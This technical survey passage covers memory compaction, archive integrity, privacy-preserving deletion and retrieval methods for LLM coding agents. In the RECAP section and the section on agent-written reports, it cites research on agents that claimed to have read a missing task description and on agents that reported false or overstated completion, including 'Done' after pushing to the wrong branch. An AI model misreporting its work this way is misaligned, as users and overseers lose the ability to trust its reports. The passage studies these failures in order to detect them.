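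The corpus covered 14,340 exchanges from six months of work. Condensing cut the searchable text from an average of 371 tokens per exchange to 38. Lewis then ran 201 queries and measured how near the top of the results the first fully relevant conversation appeared. The measure is the mean reciprocal rank:

MRR = average of 1 ÷ rank

Each search is scored by where it ranks the conversation being sought, with 1 for first place, 0.5 for second, and so on. The best search of the condensed text scored 0.717, and the best search of the originals scored 0.745. A keyword search of the originals combined with a search of the condensed text by meaning scored 0.759.

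Keyword searches did worse on the condensed text than on the originals in all 20 comparisons. Only 27% of the most distinctive terms in an exchange remained after condensing, and the lost terms included error strings and file paths. A search for an error code such as "E4127" would therefore be more likely to succeed on the originals.

These scores are rough because the data came from one developer and the five small models that graded most of the results agreed little more often than chance. Lewis also measured only whether a search found a relevant conversation, not whether an agent could then complete a task or quote a detail correctly.

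#### RECAP

*Persistent Context Graphs for Efficient Memory Compaction in LLM Agents* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) describes RECAP, which divides the history into blocks, such as a user message or a tool call with its result. Each time the user sends a new request, RECAP selects again from the full archive which blocks to put in the window. It doesn't write summaries, so a block it left out earlier can come back word for word.

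RECAP always selects every user message and the latest edit to each file. It ranks the other blocks partly by attention, the weight that a model gives to each earlier piece of text as it works. Leaving out adjustments for blocks that are unmeasured or seem outdated, the score is:

score = z(past attention) + 0.5 × z(overlap)

overlap = sum of log(N ÷ n) over the identifiers that the request and the block share

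N is the number of blocks, n is the number that contain the identifier, and z puts both measures on the same scale. For example, in a history of 120 blocks, the error code "E4127" might appear in one block and the table name "billing_ledger" in 60. A match on the error code would add log 120 (about 4.8), while a match on the table name would add only log 2 (about 0.7). RECAP then adds earlier blocks that the selected ones relied on, if there is room.

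At the start of one session, the agent listed some functions in a program. RECAP left the list out of the context window for the next seven user turns, then brought it back when the user asked the agent to check those functions and named six of them. On SWE-Together, a set of 106 coding tasks with a simulated user, RECAP restored at least one block this way in 70% of the transitions between user turns when the agent ran on Qwen3-Coder.

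Yang and colleagues also used 100 tasks from Lost-in-Conversation, where the user reveals the requirements gradually. They compared RECAP with the full history and with a summary written using Codex's prompt.

| Test and model | Full history | Summary | RECAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Together, Qwen3-Coder | 24.4 | 28.7 | 28.5 |
| SWE-Together, gpt-oss-20b | 8.2 | 8.1 | 9.0 |
| Lost-in-Conversation, Qwen3-Coder | 65.6 | 75.4 | 85.4 |
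| Lost-in-Conversation, gpt-oss-20b | 26.4 | 36.8 | 67.6 |

RECAP's largest gains were on Lost-in-Conversation, where the full histories averaged only about 1,100 tokens. Those histories would fit in any current context window, so the gains probably came from removing distracting text. On the longer tasks with Qwen3-Coder, the summary scored about the same as RECAP and used a third of the tokens. RECAP's clearest advantage there was speed. It selected blocks in 0.02 seconds, while writing a summary took 7.67 seconds.

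RECAP might miss the load test. A message such as "The release rules allow at most 5 failures" shares no identifier with r0082, so RECAP would restore the record only if the model had attended to it before or another block relied on it. RECAP also keeps its selection fixed until the next user request, so an agent that finds it needs an old result halfway through a long run would need a separate tool to fetch it.

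Yang and colleagues describe what happened when an agent couldn't tell that part of its history was missing. An earlier version of RECAP didn't protect user messages, and its selector dropped a 9,116-character task description but kept the agent's own short introduction. The agent claimed to have read the description, invented a bug in a nonexistent command, and spent about twenty steps looking for nonexistent files. RECAP now adds a notice whenever it leaves out part of the history.

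#### How they compare

| Design | What the model sees | How an original returns | What the main test measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packer and colleagues, MemGPT | recent messages and a running summary | the model searches for it | answers about five short chats |
| Ehrlich and Blackman, LCM | recent messages and summaries with pointers | the agent searches or follows a pointer | combining information from a long input |
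| Lewis, Structured Distillation | search results in their original wording | a search of the condensed text finds it | relevance of search results |
| Yang and colleagues, RECAP | selected blocks, word for word | the harness selects it for a new request | success at coding tasks |

These scores can't rank the designs because each comes from a different test. None of the tests measured whether an agent could recover an exact tool output after hours of work. This gap is common. *When Does Memory Help?* (2026) points out that papers on MemGPT and three other well-known memory systems mainly test the systems on questions about conversations, and that none measures how much the memory helps with tasks relative to its cost.

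LCM's pointers suit the migration agent best because the agent can see that more detail exists and open it at any time. RECAP's automatic selection could supplement them.

### What makes an archive trustworthy

An archive is useful as evidence only if its records haven't changed, so the harness should make it append-only, adding records but never editing them. *Graph-Based Personalized Memory for LLM Agents* (2026) describes Kumiho, a system that keeps every version of a memory and moves a separate tag to mark the active one. In the migration, if the user changed the start time to 17:00 at turn 90, the tag would move from r0005 to r0179, and both messages would remain intact.

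The agent should not be able to edit the archive, so LCM's memory tools are read-only. But a coding agent can usually run commands too, and if its account has permission to write to the archive's files, a careless command could change them. A separate service that accepts new records but no edits would prevent this.

A checksum is a short code that a program calculates from a text, and changing even one character produces a different code. Anyone who can edit a record, however, might replace its checksum as well. The harness can guard against this by including the previous checksum in each new one:

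cₙ = SHA-256(cₙ₋₁ ⊕ rₙ)

Here rₙ is the new record, cₙ₋₁ is the previous checksum, ⊕ again means appending, and SHA-256 is a standard checksum function. If someone changed "7" to "1" in r0082, that record's checksum and every later one would no longer match. They could hide the change by recalculating all of those checksums, so the harness should keep a copy of the latest one somewhere the agent can't write.

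Summaries and extracted facts are often stored in the same database as the originals, so each record also needs a label showing which kind it is. Summaries and facts should list the records they came from, and the database should reject a summary whose sources don't exist. The search tool should return the label with the text. Otherwise the agent might present a summary's "almost no failures" as the load test's own output.

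An archived record can be an exact copy and still be wrong or incomplete. If the load test ran against the wrong server, r0082 is an exact copy of a misleading result. A tool may also cut off its output before the harness receives it, or a user may write UTC and mean local time. The agent's own messages need particular care. In the RECAP example, an archive would prove only that the agent claimed to have read the task description. An archived file shows what the file contained when the copy was made, so the agent still has to check the current version.

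### Storage

Text takes up little storage. A token of English averages roughly four characters, usually one byte each, so a million tokens take up about 4 MB. A thousand sessions of that size would take up about 4 GB before compression. Lewis's six months of exchanges come to about 5.3 million tokens, or 21 MB.

An index for searching by meaning can be as large as the text. Lewis stored 384 numbers for each of 12,427 condensed entries, which takes about 19 MB at four bytes per number.

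The harness should store each message once instead of saving every request it sends to the model. By turn 60, the migration agent's history takes up about 0.6 MB, but saving all its requests would take about 18 MB. Large files matter more, since one 10 GB file uses as much space as 2,500 sessions of a million tokens each.

### Privacy

An archive also stores data nobody meant to keep, such as a password in a tool's output or customer names from billing_ledger. Chen, Zhang and colleagues measured this risk in *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) by adding made-up secrets to chat histories and then trying to extract them through questions.

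Gemma 3 12B revealed the exact secret 73% of the time when the memory held the original messages, and 29% of the time when the memory held only key facts that a model had extracted. GPT-4o-mini's rate fell from 70% to 28%. Both models' scores on ordinary questions about the user fell by only about 5 percentage points. Losing exact details can protect people, and keeping the originals in an archive removes that protection.

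A builder can reduce the risk by giving each user a separate archive, deleting sessions after a set period, and replacing passwords with a marker before the harness stores a record. A record with a marker is no longer a complete original, so its label should mention the change.

### Deleting a record and everything derived from it

If a user asks the agent to forget something, deleting the original message may not be enough. Chen and colleagues tested this on 50 histories whose secrets might also appear in the extracted facts. The table shows how often the secret could still be recovered.

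| What the harness did | Gemma 3 12B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Deleted nothing | 21% | 20% |
| Removed the secret from the original messages only | 21% | 22% |
| Also rewrote, deleted or redacted the extracted facts | 0% | 0% |

Cleaning only the originals made no measurable difference. The sample was small. The test also checked only for the exact secret, so a paraphrase could have survived even where the table shows 0%.

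Deleted information can also survive in other records, either whole or in pieces. In *AfterDeleteBench*, Saleh, Nahavandi and colleagues (2026) deleted messages containing secret codes and then asked models for the codes. When a summary still repeated the deleted message, Qwen2.5-7B gave the exact code about two thirds of the time, and it never did so without having seen the code. In another test, no record contained the whole code, but its parts remained in separate records with a rule for combining them. Three models reconstructed 62% to 99% of the codes.

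The recovery rate fell to zero when the harness looked up which summaries had used the deleted message and rebuilt them without it. Pointers therefore help with deletion as well as recall, because the harness can trace them from an original message to the summaries that used it. Saleh and colleagues had complete records of these links, which a real system may lack. Searching for related memories by similarity is less reliable. In *MemCut* (2026), facts that depended on a chain of relationships were the easiest to recover after a cleanup in 12 of 16 setups, perhaps because the records behind them shared few words with the deletion request.

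Copies may also remain in less visible places, such as backups, search indexes and unused parts of database files (Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane, 2026, *Forget the Lineage*). The paper also reports that when version 2.2.1 of Mem0 deletes a memory, it writes the old text into a history table.

The harness can delete records from an append-only store by encrypting each one with its own key and later destroying that key. The encrypted text stays in place but can no longer be read. The harness should calculate its checksums from the encrypted text, because someone could work out a short secret by testing every possibility against a checksum of the original.

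Linera, the system that Ameur and colleagues propose, extends this to derived records. The key for a summary depends on the keys of everything the model saw when writing it:

summary key = KDF(key₁ ⊕ key₂ ⊕ … ⊕ keyₘ ⊕ the summary's own secret)

KDF is a standard function for making keys. Once the harness destroys the key to an original, nobody can calculate the key to any summary that used that original, even from a backup. Ameur and colleagues simulated an attacker who had stolen all the files and current keys. The attacker recovered 70 of 71 secrets after ordinary deletion, 67 when each record had an independent key, and none with Linera.

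However, Linera also erases summaries that never mentioned the secret. If users delete a random share p of the originals, a summary written from f of them survives with a probability of about (1 − p)ᶠ. The migration summary covers 104 records, so deleting 1% of all records at random would erase it about 65% of the time (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁴). In the experiments, deleting 1% of messages erased 73.0% of the derived memories when the model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had worked from four turns at a time. The harness can write new summaries from the remaining originals, which takes another model call for each affected session or group of turns.

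To delete a secret, the harness needs the full range of records behind a summary, such as r0001 to r0104, even if the agent needs only the pointer to r0082. The harness can't use these links to find a second message in which the user repeated the secret, or a copy that left the system before the deletion.

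## Finding the original passage again

An archive is useful only if the agent can find the right record in it. After a few compactions, the migration agent's summary might mention only "a lock problem", while record r0116 still contains "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7". The agent could find that record again in five ways.

| Method | What the agent supplies | Works when | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|
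| Following a pointer | a record identifier | the summary includes the right identifier | the identifier is missing or wrong |
| Text-pattern search (grep) | a string or pattern | the agent knows part of the exact wording | the original uses other words |
| Ranked keyword search | several words | at least one distinctive word is right | the original contains none of the words |
| Search by meaning | a description | the agent knows only the gist | many records cover the same topic, or differ only in a code or number |
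| Running code | a short program | the answer depends on many records | the program has a mistake, or prints more than the model can see |

### How the five methods work

With a pointer, the agent can retrieve the original passage directly, however the passage is worded. If the summary contains "a lock problem [r0116]", the agent needs one lookup. If the summary gives only a range, such as r0105 to r0206 for turns 53 to 103, the agent still has to search, but through 102 records instead of the whole archive.

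An agent that has no pointer to an original can find one by searching an index. *Multimodal Filesystem Memory For Long-Horizon Embodied Agents* (2026) describes an agent for settings such as the game Minecraft. The agent searches short entries about past episodes, by text or by step number, then opens the image that an entry refers to. It saves its question along with the answer, so it can tell later why it looked at the image.

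Grep is a standard command that returns every line containing a given string. It also accepts regular expressions, which describe patterns of text. For example, `E\d{4}` matches the letter E followed by four digits. Grep needs no index, so a new record is searchable immediately. But it compares characters, so a search for "lock" also returns "clock", and a search for "lock problem" misses "lock timeout".

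Ranked keyword search accepts several words and puts the best matches first, even if no record contains all of them. The usual scoring formula, BM25, adds up this quantity for each word in the query:

w × f(k₁ + 1) ÷ (f + k₁(1 − b + bL))

Here w is higher for rarer words, f is the number of times the word appears in the record, and L is the record's length divided by the average length. The constants k₁ and b are typically about 1.2 and 0.75. Suppose a manual page is five times the average length and mentions "lock" ten times, while an error message is a tenth of the average length and mentions it once. The page scores 1.49w and the error message 1.58w, so the error message ranks higher.

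Search by meaning uses a model to convert each record and the query into lists of numbers, then returns the records whose numbers are closest to the query's. It can match "could not get access to the table" with "lock timeout". It is poor at separating near-identical records, as Zahn and Chana's similarity scores suggest, so it may confuse an error on shard 7 with one on shard 3. It also normally returns the nearest records even when none is relevant, so the agent gets no clear sign that the search failed.

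The agent can also run its own code over the archive. In *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), the model doesn't start by reading the long text. A Python session holds the text in a variable called `context`, and the model writes code to search it, cut it up or send parts of it to another model. This invented program lists every error code in the migration archive:

```python
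import re

codes = {}
for record in archive:
    if record["type"] == "tool output":
        for code in re.findall(r"\bE\d{4}\b", record["content"]):
            codes.setdefault(code, []).append(record["id"])
print(codes)
```

It prints `{'E4127': ['r0116']}`. The agent only has to guess the form of an error code, not any word in the message. A program can also count failures across thirty load tests or compare their dates, which would otherwise take many separate searches.

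However, the model receives only part of a long printout. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026), which uses a newer version of this design, cuts the output of each block of code at 20,000 characters. If a program prints 500 matching records, the important one could be cut off, so the program should print the number of matches first. When the code sends text to another model, the reply is a derived record, so the program should also print the original lines. These calls can also become too numerous, and one version of the prompt in *Recursive Language Models* instructs the model to combine them rather than make 1,000 separate ones.

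### GrepMem

*Forget Freely, Grep Later* (Yang, Shi and Zhao, 2026) tests how well an agent can manage with pattern search alone. Its system, GrepMem, combines a summary with a complete plain-text log and one search tool.

The model has a window of 32,768 tokens, and each compaction leaves only the instructions, the task and a summary in the window. The harness logs every message, tool call, tool output and summary. After the first compaction, the model can search this log with a tool called `grep_history`.

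The tool ignores case and searches the log line by line. By default it returns ten matches at a time, oldest first, with one line of context on either side. It labels each match with its turn and source, and each response begins with a count of matches by source, such as tool outputs or summaries. The model can request the count alone. The tool cuts long lines to 300 characters and each response to 6,000, and it leaves out the results of earlier searches because they would repeat the same lines.

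#### The tests

Yang, Shi and Zhao compared GrepMem with four other ways of managing the window, all using Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model:

- a summary with no log
- masking, which replaces old tool outputs with a short placeholder
- a version of MemGPT, with a summary, a notepad and searchable messages
- the full history, which simply stops when the window is full

Each version trained separately on 4,000 practice tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results. The reward depended only on the final answers, not on the quality of the searches or summaries.

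Two of the five tests come from ContextBench, which *Context Language Models* (Shao, Shen and colleagues, 2026) introduced. The model receives 33,000 to 968,000 tokens of records in small batches, then must answer 24 questions. In one test, it must return the exact value stored under a key. In the other, it must find or count lines in service logs, such as the error lines from a service called "billing".

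BCP-Multi gives the model three research questions at once and 100,000 documents, so the model has to keep its findings on one question while it works on the others. AMA-Bench contains questions about recordings of other agents at work, including why something happened and how the state of a system changed. In one version, every method can search the recording, while in the other, the model receives it in pieces and sees the questions only afterwards.

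The table shows accuracy after training, with accuracy before training in brackets. It leaves out the full-history version, which scored lowest on every test.

| Test | Summary only | Masking | MemGPT version | GrepMem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ContextBench, exact values | 13.9% (10.9%) | 20.7% (13.3%) | 99.9% (95.8%) | 97.4% (93.9%) |
| ContextBench, logs | 6.6% (6.6%) | 6.6% (5.5%) | 50.0% (48.9%) | 95.3% (75.0%) |
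| BCP-Multi | 38.1% (45.2%) | 34.8% (18.6%) | 39.9% (34.4%) | 46.9% (40.9%) |
| AMA-Bench, searchable recording | 45.5% (45.5%) | 44.5% (42.3%) | 46.4% (45.4%) | 46.3% (46.9%) |
| AMA-Bench, recording in pieces | 45.2% (41.7%) | 44.9% (42.1%) | 45.4% (46.1%) | 46.1% (45.8%) |

#### Exact values and logs

The ContextBench results are strong evidence that a searchable log can recover details that a summary loses. About 15% of the practice tasks resembled ContextBench, which may have helped GrepMem, but it was far ahead of the summary even before training.

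The test is easy in one respect, because each question contains the words to search for. A model asked for the value of key K00084 can search for "K00084". The migration agent has only "a lock problem", and ContextBench doesn't measure how well a model can find a passage from such a vague description.

The MemGPT version also kept the full messages and did slightly better on exact values, so its search tool probably explains its 50.0% on logs. That tool finds whole messages containing a fixed string and counts them, but a message can hold many log lines, and a question may involve two conditions, such as an error from a particular service. GrepMem's tool can match both conditions in one pattern and count the lines. The MemGPT version also used 8.6 million tokens per stream of records, compared with 2.5 million for GrepMem and 2.1 million for the summary alone.

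#### Where the log added little

After training on BCP-Multi, GrepMem scored 8.8 points higher than the summary alone, but other measurements make this lead less convincing. Before training, the summary alone scored 45.2% and GrepMem scored 40.9%. Training raised GrepMem's score and lowered the summary's. The summary alone had scored 42.9% at the evaluation just before the reported one, so part of the gap may come from an unlucky final measurement. GrepMem's best reported score is only 1.7 points above the summary's score before training.

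On AMA-Bench, the log made almost no difference to scores. When the model received the recording in pieces, GrepMem scored 0.9 points higher than the summary alone, but it used 2.3 times as many tokens and searched about 19 times per recording. Even on recordings longer than the window, its 2.3-point lead was not statistically significant. Yang, Shi and Zhao explain that many of the questions are about causes or changes of state, which a summary can preserve.

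Searching the log therefore helps an agent most when it needs an exact value or a particular event. How much it would help other models is uncertain, because all of these results come from one small model with a context window far smaller than those of current commercial models.

### Matching words or matching meaning

Sen, Kasturi and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grep All You Need?*, compared grep with search by meaning on 116 questions from LongMemEval. They used ten combinations of model and harness, including their own harness, Chronos. They also varied whether the harness put the results directly into the context window or saved them in a file that the model had to open or search.

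| Harness and model | Grep, results in window | Grep, results in file | Meaning, results in window | Meaning, results in file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos with Claude Opus 4.6 | 93.1% | 80.2% | 83.6% | 81.9% |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 93.1% | 55.2% | 75.9% | 67.2% |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81.9% | 81.0% | 75.0% | 82.8% |
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.7% | 68.1% | 75.0% | 79.3% |

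Grep beat search by meaning in all ten combinations when the results were in the context window, but search by meaning won in five when the results were in a file. Codex's score with grep fell by almost 38 points when it had to open a file to see the results. For short results, a builder should put the matching lines directly into the window.

Grep beat search by meaning in every comparison in the paper's first experiment, but not in the second, which added unrelated sessions step by step. With the complete histories, search by meaning scored higher in five of the nine combinations with both scores available. Grep with Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code scored 94.0% with these histories, up from 76.7% in the first experiment, although the questions and histories were the same. The paper doesn't explain this 17-point difference, which is larger than most of the gaps between grep and search by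 meaning.

The grep condition also didn't always test grep alone. Chronos gives the model 15 results from a search by meaning at the start of each question, even when the model can use only grep afterwards. In every condition, the searchable text included dated events that a model had extracted from the conversations. Sen and colleagues don't claim that grep is better in general, and their results are better evidence that builders need to test a search method in the harness that will use it.

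#### Repeated keyword searches

*When Your Agent Opens the Chat App* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested ranked keyword search in a system called ReFind. ReFind leaves chat logs unchanged and lets a model search them up to four times, saving useful passages as notes before it answers. Each match is returned with the two turns before and after it.

ReFind gives extra weight to conversations with several matches. It ranks each turn by its own BM25 score and by the total score of its session, then combines the two ranks:

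score = 1 ÷ (60 + turn's rank) + 1 ÷ (60 + session's rank)

For example, a turn ranked eighth in the top session scores 0.0311. A turn ranked third in the ninth-best session scores 0.0304, so the turn from the top session moves ahead of it.

On about 2,800 questions, ReFind averaged 58.2% with GPT-4o-mini, compared with 53.2% for the best system that first organises its records into a graph and 48.8% for a single BM25 search. Li and colleagues took the other systems' scores from an earlier paper. ReFind scored only 8.8% on questions that required combining several facts when some of them had changed, but no other system did better.

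Li and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of ReFind and tested each version with GPT-5-mini on two small sets from LongMemEval.

| Version | 50 questions, about 115,000 tokens each | 15 questions, about 500,000 tokens each |
|---|---|---|
| Full ReFind | 93.2% | 89.3% |
| Search by meaning instead of keywords | 91.3% | 82.2% |
| Keywords and meaning combined | 91.3% | 86.7% |
| No neighbouring turns | 84.0% | 84.4% |
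| Only one search | 84.7% | 68.9% |
| Repeated keyword search without ReFind's additions | 78.7% | 82.2% |

On the 50-question set, keyword search got about one more question right than search by meaning, a difference too small to show that either is better. Including the neighbouring turns and searching repeatedly made larger differences. A model can use a name or date from its first results in the next search, and the neighbouring turns can show what a word such as "it" refers to.

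One of ReFind's additions is to exclude each session it returns from later searches. This saves space in an archive of many short chats, but it would not suit a coding agent. If the migration agent's whole history is a single session, the first search would hide all of it from later ones.

The size of the archive also affects the choice of search method. *BM25 Wins at Scale* (2026) compared methods on document collections that grew about 450-fold, using the same questions throughout. From about 10 million tokens upwards, BM25 was the most accurate at every size where the methods could be compared, and its lead eventually reached almost 20 points. Searches directed by an agent worked best after a ranked search had narrowed down the documents. Three of ReFind's six authors also worked on this study, so the two papers are not fully independent.

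Ten sessions of a million tokens each would reach that size. A builder with an archive of many sessions could therefore use ranked search to pick a few likely sessions, then let the agent search them with grep.

### Reading around a match

A matching line often lacks the information needed to interpret it. The agents in Belcak, Muralidharan and colleagues (2026), *You don't need long context*, therefore use grep to find a line, then a second command to read a passage of up to 8,000 characters around it. Another command suggests synonyms for a search term.

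Belcak and colleagues compared this method with putting whole documents into the window. The table gives the results for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Test | Whole input in the window | Selective reading |
|---|---|---|
| RULER, mostly finding planted facts | 65.5% | 96.4% |
| BABILong, reasoning about planted facts | 70.7% | 94.0% |
| LongBench v2, varied long documents | 70.8% | 72.6% |
| AA-LCR, reasoning across real documents | 82.0% | 83.0% |

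The gains were large for facts planted in unrelated text and small for realistic documents. Claude Opus 4.5 also gained a lot on RULER, but the inputs were 256,000 and 500,000 tokens long, too long for its 200,000-token window. GPT-5.6 Sol's window was large enough to hold them, so its result is the fairer comparison.

Belcak and colleagues argue that the same method could recover details lost in compaction, such as the result of one coin toss out of many, if the harness kept every message in a readable file. They did not test an agent that combines compaction with a file of its own history. GrepMem combines the two, and its results support the argument when the lost details are exact values or log entries.

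### A worked search

Suppose the migration agent compacts its history again at turn 162, and the new summary mentions only "a lock problem". At turn 170, the user asks for the exact error message. The agent has a tool like GrepMem's, which also searches old summaries. The table shows an invented series of searches.

| Pattern | Result | What the agent can infer |
|---|---|---|
| `deadlock` | no matches | The log may use a different word. |
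| `lock` | 214 lines, many of them with "clock" or "blocked" | The pattern is too broad. |
| `shard.*lock` | "One shard had a lock timeout.", labelled as the summary from turn 111 | This is a paraphrase, but "timeout" is a useful new search term. |
| `lock.?timeout` | a manual page in r0064, a tool output in r0116 and the summary from turn 111 | r0116 is probably the original. |

The third pattern matches lines where "shard" comes before "lock". It matches the summary but not the original, where "lock" comes first. If the agent stopped there, it could report a lock timeout, but not the code or the shard.

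The fourth pattern allows at most one character between the two words, so it would also find a setting called `lock_timeout`. The agent now opens r0115 to r0118 to see what happened around the error:

- r0115 is a command that checks every shard.
- r0116 is its output, "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7".
- r0117 and r0118 are the agent's next command and its output, which concern a different task.

The command shows that the error didn't come from the load test. The later records contain no second attempt on shard 7, so the agent has no evidence that the problem went away. A last search of the archive for `E4127` finds only r0116. The agent can now quote the message and give its turn and record number.

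A BM25 ranked search for "lock problem shard" might have found r0116 on the first attempt, because BM25 treats "lock" as a whole word and doesn't require "problem" to appear. Search by meaning might have found it too, but could have ranked the manual page on lock timeouts first. A pointer in the summary would have made these searches unnecessary.

### How a search can mislead

| Failure | Sign | Response |
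|---|---|---|
| A paraphrase hides the search term | no matches, although a summary mentions the event | Try synonyms, words from older summaries, the form of the missing value, or search by meaning. |
| Too many matches | a high count, or further pages of results | Add a second term, or limit the search by date or type of record. |
| The wrong occurrence | several matches with different dates or subjects | Compare the dates and read the records around each match. |
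| A summary looks like the original | a "summary" label, or vague wording | Search only user messages and tool outputs. |
| The agent treats an empty result as proof | a claim that something never happened after one or two searches | Check that the search works, then list all the records that could contain the event. |

#### The wrong occurrence

The passage that best matches the words of a question can describe a different event from the one the user means. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user asks on 11 March 2023 whether they visited a museum with a friend two months ago. The first search finds a visit to a science museum with a friend, which matches "museum" and "friend" but took place in October 2022. It also finds a February visit with the user's father, and a January lecture at a history museum with no mention of a friend.

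The model saves all of these, searches again within January, and answers "No". It would have answered "Yes" if it had relied on the match with the most words in common. ReFind's prompt tells the model to search without dates first and narrow the dates afterward, because people sometimes mention an event long after it happened. The same precaution would help in the migration if the agent had run several load tests and the user asked about the one before the last change.

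#### When nothing matches

An empty search result can mean that the event never happened, that the agent searched for the wrong words, or that the search didn't cover the right records. The record may also have been deleted, or the tool may have stopped early. GrepMem's tool returns an error if a search takes longer than ten seconds, but another tool might return an empty result.

A calculation shows how little one failed search proves. Suppose there is a 50% chance that an error occurred, and a typical search would find it 70% of the time if it did. After one empty result, the chance that the error occurred is still 23%:

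0.5 × 0.3 ÷ (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5) = 0.23

If two searches were independent, the chance that both fail would be 8%, but searches are rarely independent. If the agent wrongly assumes that the message contains "deadlock", searches for "deadlock on shard" and "deadlock detected" will both fail.

When a search returns nothing, the agent can first check the search tool by looking for something it knows is in the archive, such as "billing_ledger". If that also returns nothing, the problem is in the search or the archive. In a similar check in *Context Language Models*, an agent saves a batch of records to a file and uses grep to confirm that the file contains 100 records.

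When ReFind saves no passages, the model that writes the answer receives the sentence "No conversation history relevant to the question was found," which leaves out the words the other model searched for. A harness should pass on the patterns, dates and record types used in the search, so that the agent can tell the user "I searched tool outputs from turns 1 to 169 for 'deadlock' and found nothing" instead of "There was no deadlock."

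If the user needs a firm answer, the agent should list every record with a feature that any relevant record must have, then read them all, instead of searching for wording it has guessed. For example, to find out whether anything went wrong on shard 7, it could list every tool output that mentions the shard, along with the output of every command that checked all the shards.

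## Checking a memory against files and live tools

Suppose the migration agent has found r0116 and can quote "E4127 lock timeout on shard 7" exactly. The record shows that a tool returned this error at turn 58. An administrator may have fixed the problem since then, so at turn 170 the agent has to query the shard to find out whether it still exists.

### Past record and present state

The archive records what the agent saw or was told, while the workspace shows what is true now. An agent that confuses the two may report an old setting as current, or read today's setting and claim that the user asked for it.

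| Question | Example | Where to look | What this can't show |
|---|---|---|---|
| A past quote | What did the user write about billing_ledger? | the original message, r0005 | whether the rule still applies |
| A current setting | What is the lock timeout on shard 7? | the database itself | what the setting was at turn 58 |
| A past measurement | How many requests failed in the load test? | the original output, r0082 | how the system performs now |
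| A claim that work was done | Did the agent back up billing_ledger? | the archive for the command and its output, and the backup storage for the result | whether the backup is usable, unless someone restores it |

*PACMI* (2026), a paper on outdated memories, scores an answer as wrong if it presents an old memory as current, but treats the same memory as legitimate evidence when the question is about the past. A harness therefore shouldn't delete a memory just because the fact it records has changed.

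### Has the file changed since the agent read it?

If a file hasn't changed since the agent read it, the archived copy is still accurate. There are three common ways to check.

| Method | What it shows | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Checksum | whether the contents differ | It misses a change that someone made and then undid. |
| Version history, such as Git | what changed, when, and under whose account | It covers only tracked files, and its log omits edits that nobody has committed. |
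| Modification time | when the file was last written, according to the file system | Programs can update the time without changing the text, or change the text and restore an old time. |

The checksum is the most reliable test of whether two versions match, but the harness has to calculate it when the agent first reads the file. It should cover the whole file, even if the agent read only part of it.

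An agent can also use version history to explain the change. In Git, `git diff 4f2a91c -- migrate.sql` compares the file on disk, including any uncommitted edits, with the version in an earlier commit, `4f2a91c` (an invented identifier).

Modification times are quick to check but easy to misread. Downloading a fresh copy of a project can give every file a new time, even if the contents are months old. Restoring a backup can change a file's contents but give it a time from before the agent's last read, so a check that looks only for newer times would miss the change. A harness can check the time first, then compare checksums if the time differs or a mistake would be serious.

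#### Checks before an edit

*Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes the risk that a formatting program, the user or another agent may change a file after an agent reads it but before the agent edits it. The article also describes a check that compares the file's modification time with the time of the last read.

Claude Code's current rule is looser. According to Anthropic's *Tools reference*, versions before 2.1.208 refused any edit to a file that had changed since the last read. Claude Code now allows the edit if the text to be replaced still matches the current file exactly and unambiguously, and if it can read the file without asking for permission. The result includes a note that the file contains other changes. Newer models can also edit or overwrite some files they haven't read in the conversation, while Claude Opus 4.6 and older models must read them first.

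This protects the file better than it protects the agent's memory of the file. Suppose the agent remembers that the migration script copies 500 rows at a time, but the user has since changed this to 100. The agent can still edit an unrelated line, and unless it acts on the notice and rereads the file, it may keep planning for batches of 500.

Overwriting a whole file is riskier than replacing a specific passage, because the tool has no old text to match against the file. A builder can have the harness compare the file's checksum with the one from the last read immediately before writing, and refuse the write if they differ.

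### Notes and reports that the agent wrote

Some files in the workspace contain the agent's own notes. Suppose a faulty summary gives the start time for writes as 19:00, and the agent copies this into a file called plan.md. Fifty turns later, it finds 19:00 in both places and takes the file as confirmation. But the file is a derived record, and the agreement adds no evidence. Bayes' rule shows why:

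odds after = odds before × P(file has 19:00 | 19:00 is right) ÷ P(file has 19:00 | 19:00 is wrong)

The agent copied the time from the summary into the file, so the file would contain 19:00 whether or not that time was right. The probability of finding 19:00 there is about 1 in both cases, so finding it doesn't change the odds that the time is right. The user's message in r0005 is better evidence because its wording doesn't depend on the summary.

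Text the agent wrote can still be direct evidence of some things. The commands in a migration script determine what the script will do, whoever wrote them. But a comment in the script such as "tested on shard 7" is only a claim. The harness's log of file writes can show whether the agent wrote the comment.

Reports of finished work need the same caution. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 235 of the unfaithful claims (69.3%) overstated success. In one case, an agent passed 225 tests, pushed its changes and reported "Done". But the push didn't update the intended pull request, which tracked a branch in the contributor's own copy of the repository. The agent had pushed to a branch in the main repository instead.

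*AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports with records of their actions, the files they delivered and the feedback they had received. This evidence contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed completion, and none of the 21 that admitted failure or partial completion. These numbers are small, but they suggest that an agent's report of a failed backup deserves more trust than its report of a completed one.

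*AgentSWE* warns that a "completed" entry in a log doesn't prove that the workspace reached the intended state. In another case from the paper, an agent said that a change to the workspace had been applied exactly once. The records showed that nobody had applied it locally, and a file was still missing from the local list.

Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, proposes that an agent's report can mark an attempt as ready to check, but only independent evidence can mark the work as complete. Jarmak also reports results from 1,750 runs on 50 tasks, in which one model submitted work every time but solved only 44% of its tasks.

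The problem can spread between agents. In Claude Code, a main agent receives a helper's final text but not the helper's tool calls or their outputs. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) quotes Anthropic's admission that Claude Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them". A harness should archive the helper's tool outputs so the main agent can check them.

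### When rerunning a tool is a fair check

Rerunning a tool tests an old result only if the inputs are the same and the tool always gives the same output for those inputs. The rerun should also leave the system unchanged.

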